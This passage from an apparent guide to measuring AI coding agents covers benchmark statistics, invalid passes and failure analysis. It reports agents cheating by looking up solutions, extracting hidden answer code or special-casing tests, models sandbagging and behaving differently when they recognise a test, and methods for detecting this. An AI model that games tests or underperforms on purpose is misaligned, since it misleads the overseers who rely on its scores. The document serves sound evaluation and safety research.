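Part of the gap between the two studies comes from their different denominators. Kouremetis and colleagues found signs of cheating in 78 passes, which is 37.1% of the passes but 15.4% of all 506 runs. CAISI reports its rate as a share of all runs, and on that basis the gap shrinks from more than a hundredfold to about fiftyfold.

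The definitions differ as well. Kouremetis and colleagues count a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the challenge by name, even if it didn't find or use a solution. Their agents also had dedicated web-search tools and, in this condition, no instruction against using them to find solutions. CAISI's agents could search the web only through ordinary programming tools.

The two studies also tested mostly different models. CAISI found successful lookups only for o3 and GPT-5, the more recent and capable agents in its sample. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 models, most of them newer. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1-0528, and neither found it passing by looking up an answer.

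A direct comparison exists only for the effect of the instructions. When Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the runs with a prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the share of passes with signs of cheating fell from 37.1% to 5.9%. A tester therefore cannot use the cheating rate from a published audit to correct another set of scores.

They also did not correct their 37.1% figure for errors. They refined their judge by reading several hundred transcripts but did not measure its accuracy independently before the study. The human review reduces this problem but does not show how many cases every check missed.

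### Tests with no honest solution

Another way to measure cheating is to give agents tasks that they cannot pass honestly. For example, a tester could take a task that asks for a function to add two numbers and change one test to expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent can pass only by breaking the instruction, for instance by writing a special case for that test, so the pass rate is a cheating rate, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended. An honest agent can report the contradiction.

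Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. According to NIST, some leading models cheated on these in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions in the same study reduced cheating from over 85% to as low as 1%. Their own audit found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, so the tendency of more capable models to cheat more may not hold outside impossible tasks.

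These tests show what an agent will do when it has no honest way to pass. They do not show how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are invalid, because an agent that can solve a task has less reason to cheat. The tests can also be used to check scanners, because every pass is a known case of cheating. The share of passes that a scanner flags is therefore its detection rate, at least for this kind of cheating.

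### Failure, success or no result

A tester who finds invalid passes can count them as failures, drop those runs, or count them as successes. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

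The table shows the result of each rule for GPT-5.6 Sol and for the invented agent described earlier, which passed 14 of 20 runs but copied the fix in five of them.

| Treatment of invalid passes | What the rule assumes | Invented agent | GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The agent would have failed without the shortcut | 45% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop the runs | The agent would have done as well as in comparable runs | 60% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
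| Count as successes | The agent would have passed anyway, or the shortcut is part of the ability | 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Dropping the runs with cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, so that interval is very wide. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

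The experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues helps to test these assumptions, because the same models attempted the same tasks with and without instructions against cheating. The milder prompt told them to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer. These pass rates come from the study's counts, and "drop" here removes every run with signs of cheating, including failures:

| Treatment of runs with signs of cheating | No instruction (%) | Milder prompt (%) | Harsher prompt (%) |
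|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 26.1 | 36.0 | 34.4 |
| Drop | 38.9 | 44.3 | 37.6 |
| Count passes as successes | 41.5 | 42.2 | 36.6 |

Counting passes with signs of cheating as failures clearly understated what the agents could do. Under this rule, the pass rate was 26.1% when the agents had no instruction about cheating. When told not to cheat, they passed at least 34% of tasks with no sign of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks without an instruction, but 11 of those passes showed signs of cheating, so it got credit for only 8. It passed 20 tasks cleanly with the milder prompt and 14 with the harsher one. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so single results are noisy, but both numbers are far above 8.

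This also weakens the paper's claim that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. That figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed 10 tasks without an instruction, but only 2 of them cleanly. With the milder prompt it passed 9 cleanly, so most of its original score was probably within its ability. Cursor's sealed rerun supports the same conclusion.

Dropping runs in which the agent cheated is a risky compromise. With the milder prompt, it gave a higher pass rate than counting every pass as a success, because it also removed runs in which the agent cheated and still failed. Dropping only the invalid passes would bias the rate downward, because those failed runs would stay. Both methods also change the mix of tasks unless agents cheat equally often on easy and hard ones.

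The rule for which passes count can reverse a comparison. *The Verification Horizon* compares two versions of a model on SWE-bench Verified, one trained normally and one trained with penalties for suspicious behaviour. When all passes counted as successes, the penalised version scored 12 points lower, 65.7% against 77.8%. When flagged passes counted as failures, it scored 28 points higher, 65.0% against 36.5%. The second comparison is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it probably favours the penalised version. The same monitor supplied the penalties and flagged the passes, so the model may have learned to avoid the patterns the monitor detects while still taking some shortcuts.

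For a published score, counting invalid passes as failures is the best default because it gives no credit for shortcuts and does not disadvantage agents that follow the rules. The report should also give the number of invalid passes and the score with them counted as successes. If the difference matters, the tester should close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks, because no scoring rule can show whether the agent could have solved them without it. With the harsher prompt, scores under the three rules differed by only 3 points, mainly because so little cheating remained to classify.

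The tester should decide which passes count before seeing the scores, and apply the same rule to every agent. The rule has to cover borderline cases, such as an agent that searched for a solution, found nothing and solved the task itself. That pass is valid evidence of capability, although the tester should count the search separately as an attempt to find a solution. If the agent read a solution and then wrote something different, the transcript may not show whether it could have solved the task alone. The tester can label such passes "undetermined" and calculate the score with and without them.

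A safety team needs to be especially careful about counting invalid passes as failures by default, because this can make a model look less capable than it is. METR based its risk judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, not on its own 11.3-hour figure. From that evidence, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

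## Repeating runs and stating the uncertainty

Once a tester has decided which passes count, the results form a grid with a row for each task and a column for each run, and the score is the average of the grid. The score would have been different with other tasks of the same kind or another round of runs, and the tester should estimate by how much.

### Chance in the tasks and chance in the runs

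Chance affects a score in two ways. The tasks are a sample, and a different set of 89 terminal tasks might have been easier. The agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The best and worst scores from ten runs of the same setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be luck. A temperature of zero should in theory make a model deterministic, but it did not reduce the variation, because inference servers introduce small numerical differences. It also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

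Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs / *K*) / *n*

The variance between tasks is the spread of the agent's true pass rates, which extra runs cannot change. Miller considers a case where these rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running every task twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running every task six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of tasks halves the variance of the score.

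Extra runs of the same tasks usually do little to reduce the uncertainty in a coding agent's score, because an agent tends to pass a given task every time or never. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and most tasks ended with either no passes or five. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and never passed. Its wrong patches for the same task were much more alike than its patches for different tasks, so it was probably repeating the same misreading of the bug report. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 always passes about a third of them, always fails about a third, and varies on the rest.

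Whether the choice of tasks matters depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the institute's 2026 guide to evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on exactly these tasks, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar tasks. A company that reruns a fixed set of tasks after every product update needs only benchmark accuracy, and it can make that estimate as precise as it likes by adding runs. A claim that an agent can repair Python software depends on generalized accuracy. According to NIST, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

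### Succeeding once in k runs, or every time

An average pass rate estimates the probability that a single run succeeds. For *k* runs of the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do.

The agent in the earlier example, which has a 70% chance of passing each task, has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, and a pass^5 of 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. A second invented agent always passes half the tasks and has a 40% chance of passing each of the others. Its average is also 70%, but its pass@5 is 96.1% and its pass^5 is 50.5%. The average does not show that the second agent is far more consistent.

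To estimate these measures from *m* runs of a task, of which *c* passed, Bjarnason and colleagues use:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*. If an agent passed three of five runs, there are ten possible pairs of runs. One pair contains no pass, so pass@2 is 90%, and three contain two passes, so pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the observed pass rate of 60% would give 36% for pass^2, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. The formulas require at least *k* runs of every task, and the tester averages the results over all tasks.

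Real agents are much more like the second invented agent than the first. The table compares two of Bjarnason and colleagues' results with the values that the same average would give if every task were equally hard:

| Agent | Average (%) | pass@5 (%) | pass@5 if equally hard (%) | pass^5 (%) | pass^5 if equally hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 87.9 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
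| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 99.4 | 49.1 | 10.3 |

Nobody should therefore calculate pass@5 or pass^5 from a published average. For DeepSWE-preview, the calculation would be wrong by 35 points for pass@5.

pass@k suits a claim that an agent can do a task at all, or a security estimate in which an attacker can keep trying. It suits ordinary use only if someone can recognise the successful attempt among the *k*. A developer with a good test suite can do this, but one who must accept the first patch gets the average rate. pass@k also accumulates grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of an agent's bad attempts at a task, independently each time, the agent has a 23% chance of at least one undeserved pass in five.

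pass^k suits a claim that an agent handles a task reliably. It covers repetitions of one task, though, and a company more often gives an agent five different tasks. If those tasks are drawn at random, both invented agents have the same 16.8% chance of passing all five, even though the second has a pass^5 of 50.5%.

### Clustering runs by task

Suppose another agent passes 65% of its runs on 89 tasks, with five runs per task. The usual formula for a proportion treats the 445 runs as independent and gives a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 445), or 2.3 percentage points. That would be right for 445 different tasks with one run each. Five runs of one task share that task's difficulty, so they carry less information than one run of each of five different tasks.

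Suppose an agent passes 65% of its runs on 89 tasks, with five runs per task, and its true pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.40 across tasks. The variance of a single result is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, of which 0.16 comes from differences between tasks and the remaining 0.0675 from differences between runs of the same task. The standard error is then √((0.16 + 0.0675/5) / 89), or 4.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of 56% to 74%. Treating all 445 runs as independent would give 61% to 69%.

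| Runs per task | Standard error if all runs were independent | Standard error for these 89 tasks | Standard error for tasks like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

The independent-runs formula gives the wrong error when each task is run more than once. At five runs per task, its error is nearly twice the correct value for performance on these 89 tasks and about half the correct value for performance on similar tasks in general.

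To calculate the standard error correctly for similar tasks, the tester averages the runs of each task, takes the standard deviation of the 89 averages, and divides it by √89. Statisticians call this a clustered standard error, with each task as a cluster.

Tasks can form clusters too. On one reading test where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Software tasks from the same repository similarly share conventions and test tools. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks come from only 11 repositories. The intervals that Dan and colleagues report for V2 treat the tasks as independent, so they are probably too narrow for a claim about unfamiliar repositories.

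NIST also recommends mixed models, which estimate each task's difficulty and each agent's ability together. These models give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. A task with a surprising estimated difficulty may be worth checking for defects.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task usually lowers both scores, so part of the chance in the task sample cancels out of the difference. A paired comparison uses this by working with the difference on each task. If the task averages of the two agents have a correlation of *r*, then:

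standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

Suppose two agents each have the standard error of 4.4 points from the example above. An unpaired comparison ignores the correlation between their scores and gives an error of 6.2 points, so the gap must exceed 12 points to be significant. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.7, the paired error is 3.4 points, and a gap of 7 points is enough.

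Extra runs help more with a comparison than with a single score, because differences between tasks partly cancel when both agents attempt the same tasks, while the noise between runs does not. In this example, going from one run per task to five cuts the error of one agent's score by 13% and the paired error by 30%, from 4.9 to 3.4 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that run-to-run noise exceeded task noise in most paired comparisons of language models. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the error from the runs. A developer testing a small change to a model should therefore prioritize more runs per task, while a tester estimating one agent's ability should prioritize more tasks.

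The number of runs needed rises quickly as the gap gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. Those figures are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and no allowance for the choice of tasks, so they apply only to claims about the benchmark's 500 tasks.

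When two agents each run once per task, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which agent is better. Dan and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in two scaffolds on the 642 tasks of V2. It solved 6 tasks only in Pi and 17 only in OpenCode. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of these 23 tasks would be equally likely to be solved in either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3% of the time. An unpaired test on the same scores, which ignores that both scaffolds ran the same tasks, gives about 8%.

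However, this was one of nine such comparisons, and running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for this problem, raises the 3% to 24%, so the difference is no longer significant. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies Holm's correction to every pair of models, which also stops testers from correcting only for the comparisons they choose to report. The library also calculates clustered errors and the number of tasks needed to detect a given gap.

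### Neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard

In 2026 an independent analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0's public results compared 26 agents. Of the 25 gaps between neighbouring ranks, 24 were small enough to be due to chance. The analysis could not distinguish between the two agents in 23% of all 325 pairs.

The main parts of the method are sound. It resampled whole tasks instead of single runs, weighted every task equally, and corrected for the number of comparisons. These choices were fixed before anyone looked at the results. Intervals calculated as if every run were independent were only half as wide, much as in the example above. Wang makes a related criticism of the Terminal-Bench paper, which measured only the noise between runs.

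The finding about neighbours is less damaging to the benchmark than it sounds, because neighbouring agents by definition have the closest scores. Ranks 5 to 13 covered only 5 points, or about 0.6 points per step. With the paired error of 3.4 points from the invented example, a gap of that size would need about 10,000 tasks to be significant. The same data separated 77% of all pairs, so the leaderboard distinguishes strong agents from weak ones well enough. *What Comes Next?* (2026) found the same pattern on a benchmark in another field. After correction, its test separated 93% of 496 pairs but only 8 of 31 neighbouring ones.

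The analysis should not have called the unseparated pairs "statistically equivalent", because failing to find a difference on 89 tasks is compatible with a real gap of several points. To claim equivalence, a tester has to state the largest gap that would not matter, such as 2 points, and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within it. It is also unclear whether the analysis used the same resampled tasks for both agents in a pair. If it did not, a paired test might have separated more pairs.

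The top score on a leaderboard is also too high on average, even if every individual score is unbiased, because the agent in first place is there partly by luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, ranked all the entries on that sample, and measured how far the winner's sample score exceeded its score on the full set. They repeated this 5,000 times and rescaled the average excess to 500 tasks. By this estimate, the 79.2% shared by the two leaders is 0.9 points too high. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

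Their method also puts 13 of the 173 entries in a leading group that the tasks cannot put in order. Xu and colleagues do not claim that these 13 are equally good. The size of the group is also uncertain. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) found in simulations that bootstrap intervals for ranks, which also use resampling, in many cases contain the true rank less often than they should.

A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the winner on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Rerunning the same tasks would remove only the luck in the runs. The same precaution applies when one team tries several prompts or scaffolds and keeps the best. For this reason, METR chooses its scaffold on a small development set and then scores the agent on separate tasks.

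### When agents pass almost everything

As scores approach 100%, confidence intervals narrow, but the benchmark also becomes less able to tell agents apart. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, with an interval from 98.4% to 99.8%. It fails 4 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1, in second place, fails 6. Their results differ on so few tasks that no paired test could find a significant difference between them. With one run of each task, even a perfect score would not be significantly better than Opus 5's. The perfect agent would win on only 4 tasks, and if both agents were equally likely to win each of those tasks, there would be a 12.5% chance that the same agent won all four.

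The 51-task Hard subset makes gaps between agents look larger without adding any tasks. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 points (13 tasks) on the full set and by 31 points (16 tasks) on Hard. Among the top four, Opus 5 solves 50 of the Hard tasks, Fable 5.1 solves 47, Astra 46, and Kimi K3 45. The uncertainty interval for Opus 5 alone runs from about 90% to nearly 100%. Separating these four agents requires a larger set of harder tasks.

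METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the lengths of the tasks tested still limit what it can measure. METR runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of the chance of success against task length, and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50% as the time horizon. If the agent passes most of the longest tasks, the crossing lies at or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

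In the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and only 5 take 16 hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. METR (2026) also found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The standard curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks, which flatten it and lengthen the estimated horizon. The usual interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of curve. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single horizons, because models tend to fail the same tasks.

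Longer tasks are the obvious way to raise a test's ceiling, but they are expensive to calibrate and harder to grade. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Tasks like these make the score depend on human judgment, which adds another source of uncertainty.

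### Errors outside the interval

All these intervals measure only chance variation. They assume that every grade is right and that the runs do not influence each other, and the second assumption was false for the agents that shared a channel. The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by about 4 points on average, removing its memory limits raised one agent's score by 6 points, and closing the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 14 points. The standard error in the 89-task example is 4.4 points, so any of these changes could matter as much as chance. Anthropic's advice to distrust gaps below 3 points allows for only part of these effects.

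Test conditions can affect a score even more than variation between runs. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the lower score was mostly due to the time limit. A confidence interval for the Terminus-2 score would have been correct for that time limit but very misleading as a measure of the model's ability.

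Reporting a second score under the other assumption is more useful than widening the interval, because many of these errors push the score in a known direction. For the invented agent, a tester might write that it passes 65% of runs, with an interval from 56% to 74% for similar tasks, and that the score falls to 61% if the suspect passes count as failures. A tester concerned about faulty tasks or crashes can also recalculate the score without them and state how many tasks or runs that removes.

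## Judging what a failure shows

One checked pass shows that an agent can do a task, but a failure can have causes other than a lack of ability. The task may be impossible, the grader may reject correct work, or the sandbox may lack a program the agent needs. The scaffold or the budget may end the run too early. The model may also refuse the task, or try a shortcut that the tester counts as a failure. A tester can conclude that the agent lacks the ability only after ruling out all of these.

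### Missing tools, conflicting prompts and scoring bugs

Small gaps in the environment can cause many failures. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which Transluce improved performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. They also cite Epoch AI's finding that better scaffolds raised leading models' performance on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. In their summary table, they write that adding missing tools "frequently" improves performance by over 10%. These two reports are limited evidence for that claim, especially since Epoch AI's figure covers scaffold improvements in general.

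They also report that tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations, citing the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that tests agents on many benchmarks, and Deng and colleagues' paper on SWE-Bench Pro. Such an error is the model's fault if it called a working tool incorrectly, but the environment's fault if a program was missing. The transcript usually shows which happened, for example through the message "command not found" when a program is missing.

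Conflicting instructions can also lower scores. In one evaluation, the benchmark's prompt told the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. Other failures come from weakness in an ability the task was not meant to test. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer-use tasks than on software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. An agent that fails a task in a graphical program may therefore still be able to write the code.

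A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, according to a 2025 post by METR on X. Kirgis and colleagues do not specify whether the figure refers to the pass rate or the time horizon. In January 2026, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks in its suite and removed another 15, generally because the description was confusing, agents could easily exploit the task, or the scoring function had errors.

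At the same time, METR moved to different evaluation software, which also affected some results. On the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. METR attributes the difference to the scaffold and its prompts. Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain the change.

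### How 42% became 95% on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce results from scientific papers, using the papers' code and data. In December 2025 its makers announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively solved the benchmark, a week after they published a score of 42% for the same model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains what changed. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* adds a result for a third scaffold.

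| Scaffold | Grading | Score of Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | Original | 33 |
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42 |
| Claude Code | Original | 78 |
| Claude Code | Corrected by hand | 95 |

CORE-Agent's makers built it to compare all models in one scaffold. In that scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored below the older Opus 4.1, which reached 51%. But Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code, so using Claude Code as the common scaffold would have understated that model's ability instead. The makers are unsure why the scaffolds affect the models differently. They suggest that the newer models may be tuned for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hinder more capable models.

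For this benchmark, the original post reports a rise of 17 percentage points, from 78% to 95%, with several causes. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as a 17% underestimate and attribute it to only one of them, overly strict intervals in the grader. The grader accepted a number if it fell within a range calculated from three manual runs. When those runs gave identical results, the range left no room for tiny rounding differences. Some tasks were also ambiguous, and the grader rejected valid interpretations. One task was impossible because its dataset had gone offline, so the makers removed it.

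The benchmark, not the agent, therefore caused about three quarters of the failures in Claude Code (17 of 22 points). These faults were much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. When a benchmark is nearly solved, the remaining failures are especially worth checking for faults in the benchmark.

As in the τ-bench study, however, checking only failures misses undeserved passes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later found 15 task-level errors in CORE-Bench and 20 tasks with exploitable shortcuts, so some passes may also be invalid.

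### Refusals

Dubois and colleagues investigated refusals on Cybench because a model had scored lower than they expected. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped partway through. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model abruptly ends the attempt, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging with the task, but the grader marks both as failures.

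A refusal counts as a failure if the claim is about usefulness, because the user gets no result. If the claim is about what the model could do for an attacker, a refusal shows only that the model declined this request in this wording. The tester can reword the task or, with the developer's help, test a version of the model without refusal training.

A model may score zero on a group of tasks because it refuses them, but refusals can be hard to distinguish from other causes. According to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks. The author notes that there were only six, mostly security contests, and suspects that Anthropic was cautious about security skills. The post does not establish that explanation, and six tasks are too few to show much.

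### What zero successes can rule out

If an agent's true success rate is *p* and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails all *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 failures, the limit is 9.5%, or about 10% using the quick approximation 3/*n*. The final column below shows why the difference between a low rate and zero matters to a security team.

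| Runs, all failed | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

By the same formula, zero successes on six independent tasks are compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

Each limit applies only to the setup and kind of task in the test. If an agent fails ten tasks three times each, it may be repeating the same mistake, as GPT-5 seems to have done in Mehta's experiment. The limit for 10 runs, 26%, is then safer than the limit for 30.

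Grading errors raise the limit too. If the grader rejects half of all correct work, 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 19%. If it rejects every correct solution, the failures put no upper limit on that rate.

An audit may also reduce the number of failures that count as evidence of inability. Suppose that 8 of the 30 runs failed because of a missing package, 6 were refusals, and 4 hit the token limit. Only 12 failures remain, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to 22%. That figure assumes that the 18 excluded runs would have gone like the others, so the tester should repair the faults and run those tasks again.

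### Raising the budget until the curve flattens

Giving an agent more tokens can turn failures into passes over a very wide range of token budgets. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Folkerts and colleagues, *Measuring AI agents' progress on multi-step cyber attack scenarios*, which found that performance rose log-linearly with token use up to 50 million tokens, meaning that each doubling added about the same number of points.

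An agent's score can appear to level off as its token budget grows, even when it is still rising. Suppose an agent scores 10% with 1 million tokens and gains 15 points for every tenfold increase (invented numbers). Going from 1 to 2 million tokens adds 4.5 points, but going from 8 to 9 million adds only 0.8. A tester who adds 1 million tokens at a time could easily conclude that the agent has reached its limit, although going from 8 to 16 million would add another 4.5 points. The tester should therefore double the budget at each step, and stop only when two or three doublings in a row add nothing detectable.

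In this example, an agent capped at 2.5 million tokens, the limit Dubois and colleagues set on Cybench, would score 16%, compared with about 35% at 50 million. Cybench's own curve may be different. On PatchBench, the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol did flatten, at $15 per task, so the tester has to measure whether and where the curve flattens for each agent and type of task.

### Supporting a claim that an agent cannot do something

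A tester who wants to make such a claim should do the following:

1. Read the failed runs by hand, or a random sample if there are too many, and record a cause for each. The reviewer should examine the finished work as well as the grade.
2. Repair faults in the tasks, grader and sandbox, then rerun every affected task. Dubois and colleagues advise dealing with problems in the environment first, because they can distort conclusions about the model.
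3. Double the budget until the score stops rising.
4. Try several scaffolds, including the one that the model's developer provides.
5. Have a person complete the task from the same instruction with the same tools. A reference solution proves that an answer exists, but its author may have had information that the agent lacked.
6. Look for refusals and signs of deliberate underperformance.
7. Report the upper limit, the exact setup, and how much better elicitation might still add.

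METR follows much of this procedure. It adjusts its scaffold on the development tasks to remove spurious failures, and after the scored runs it checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The people who attempt METR's tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. However, METR measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. This leaves less direct evidence that a person can finish the longest tasks, where a claim that agents lack an ability would matter most.

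Testers must judge how much margin to allow for better elicitation, but past gains give a rough scale. Suppose a safety policy sets its threshold at half of the tasks in some set, and an agent passes 20%, with an upper limit of 27%. If its scaffold suits it as badly as CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5, a better one could add 36 points and raise the upper limit to 63%, so the tester can't rule out that the agent crosses the threshold. The tester can justify a smaller margin after trying several scaffolds and large budgets without any gain.

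Partial progress also helps to show how close an agent came to passing. An agent that fails at the last of ten steps gets the same grade as one that fails at the first, but it is probably closer to passing. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, almost every agent failed the full tasks, but some wrote unit tests that correlated with better intermediate results.

### Deliberate underperformance and recognised tests

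All these steps assume that the model is trying to succeed, but a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In evaluations by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately answered science questions wrongly. It wrote in its reasoning that performing too well would bring a penalty. In other cases it considered underperforming but answered honestly. Kirgis and colleagues take these examples from *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The examples show that a model can sandbag, but not how often this happens in coding evaluations.

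A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it than in ordinary use. Small clues may be enough to reveal the test, such as the folder named `benchmark` that appeared in AgentHarm's error messages. A tester can remove known clues but can't easily prove that none remain.

Testers have found o3's underperformance by reading its reasoning. This fails if the provider withholds the reasoning or the model does not state its plan. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, discusses three other methods:

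- **Adding noise.** Researchers add random noise to the model's internal parameters. An honest model gets worse as the noise grows, but a sandbagging model may improve, probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance before it destroys the ability.
- **Prompting.** Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Other prompts can sometimes recover the hidden ability.
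- **Fine-tuning.** The tester trains the model further on the task. A large gain after very little training suggests that the ability was already there.

According to *What Lies Beyond Perception*, noise and fine-tuning can expose abilities that no test of the unchanged model's behaviour could, because both change the model itself. They require access to the model's parameters or training, which outside testers often lack. Noise may be less effective on harder benchmarks, where success depends on more fragile behaviour. This probably includes long coding tasks, since noise could easily spoil one of hundreds of steps. A model that researchers have deliberately locked may also be easier to unlock than one that learned to hold back in ordinary training. If any of these methods finds no hidden ability, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model was trying.

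Sandbagging mainly casts doubt on claims that an agent cannot do something or rarely succeeds. It can also distort comparisons if one model holds back more than another. An agent that fails consistently across scaffolds and budgets may still be sandbagging, because the model could hold back in all of them. A checked pass is still good evidence of ability, but a model that recognises tests may behave well in them and differently in real use.

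### Release decisions when the evidence is missing

Under a safety framework, a developer has to decide how to treat a model that might have a dangerous capability it has not shown. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR concluded that the risk was low and estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, matters more for a claim about what the model cannot do.

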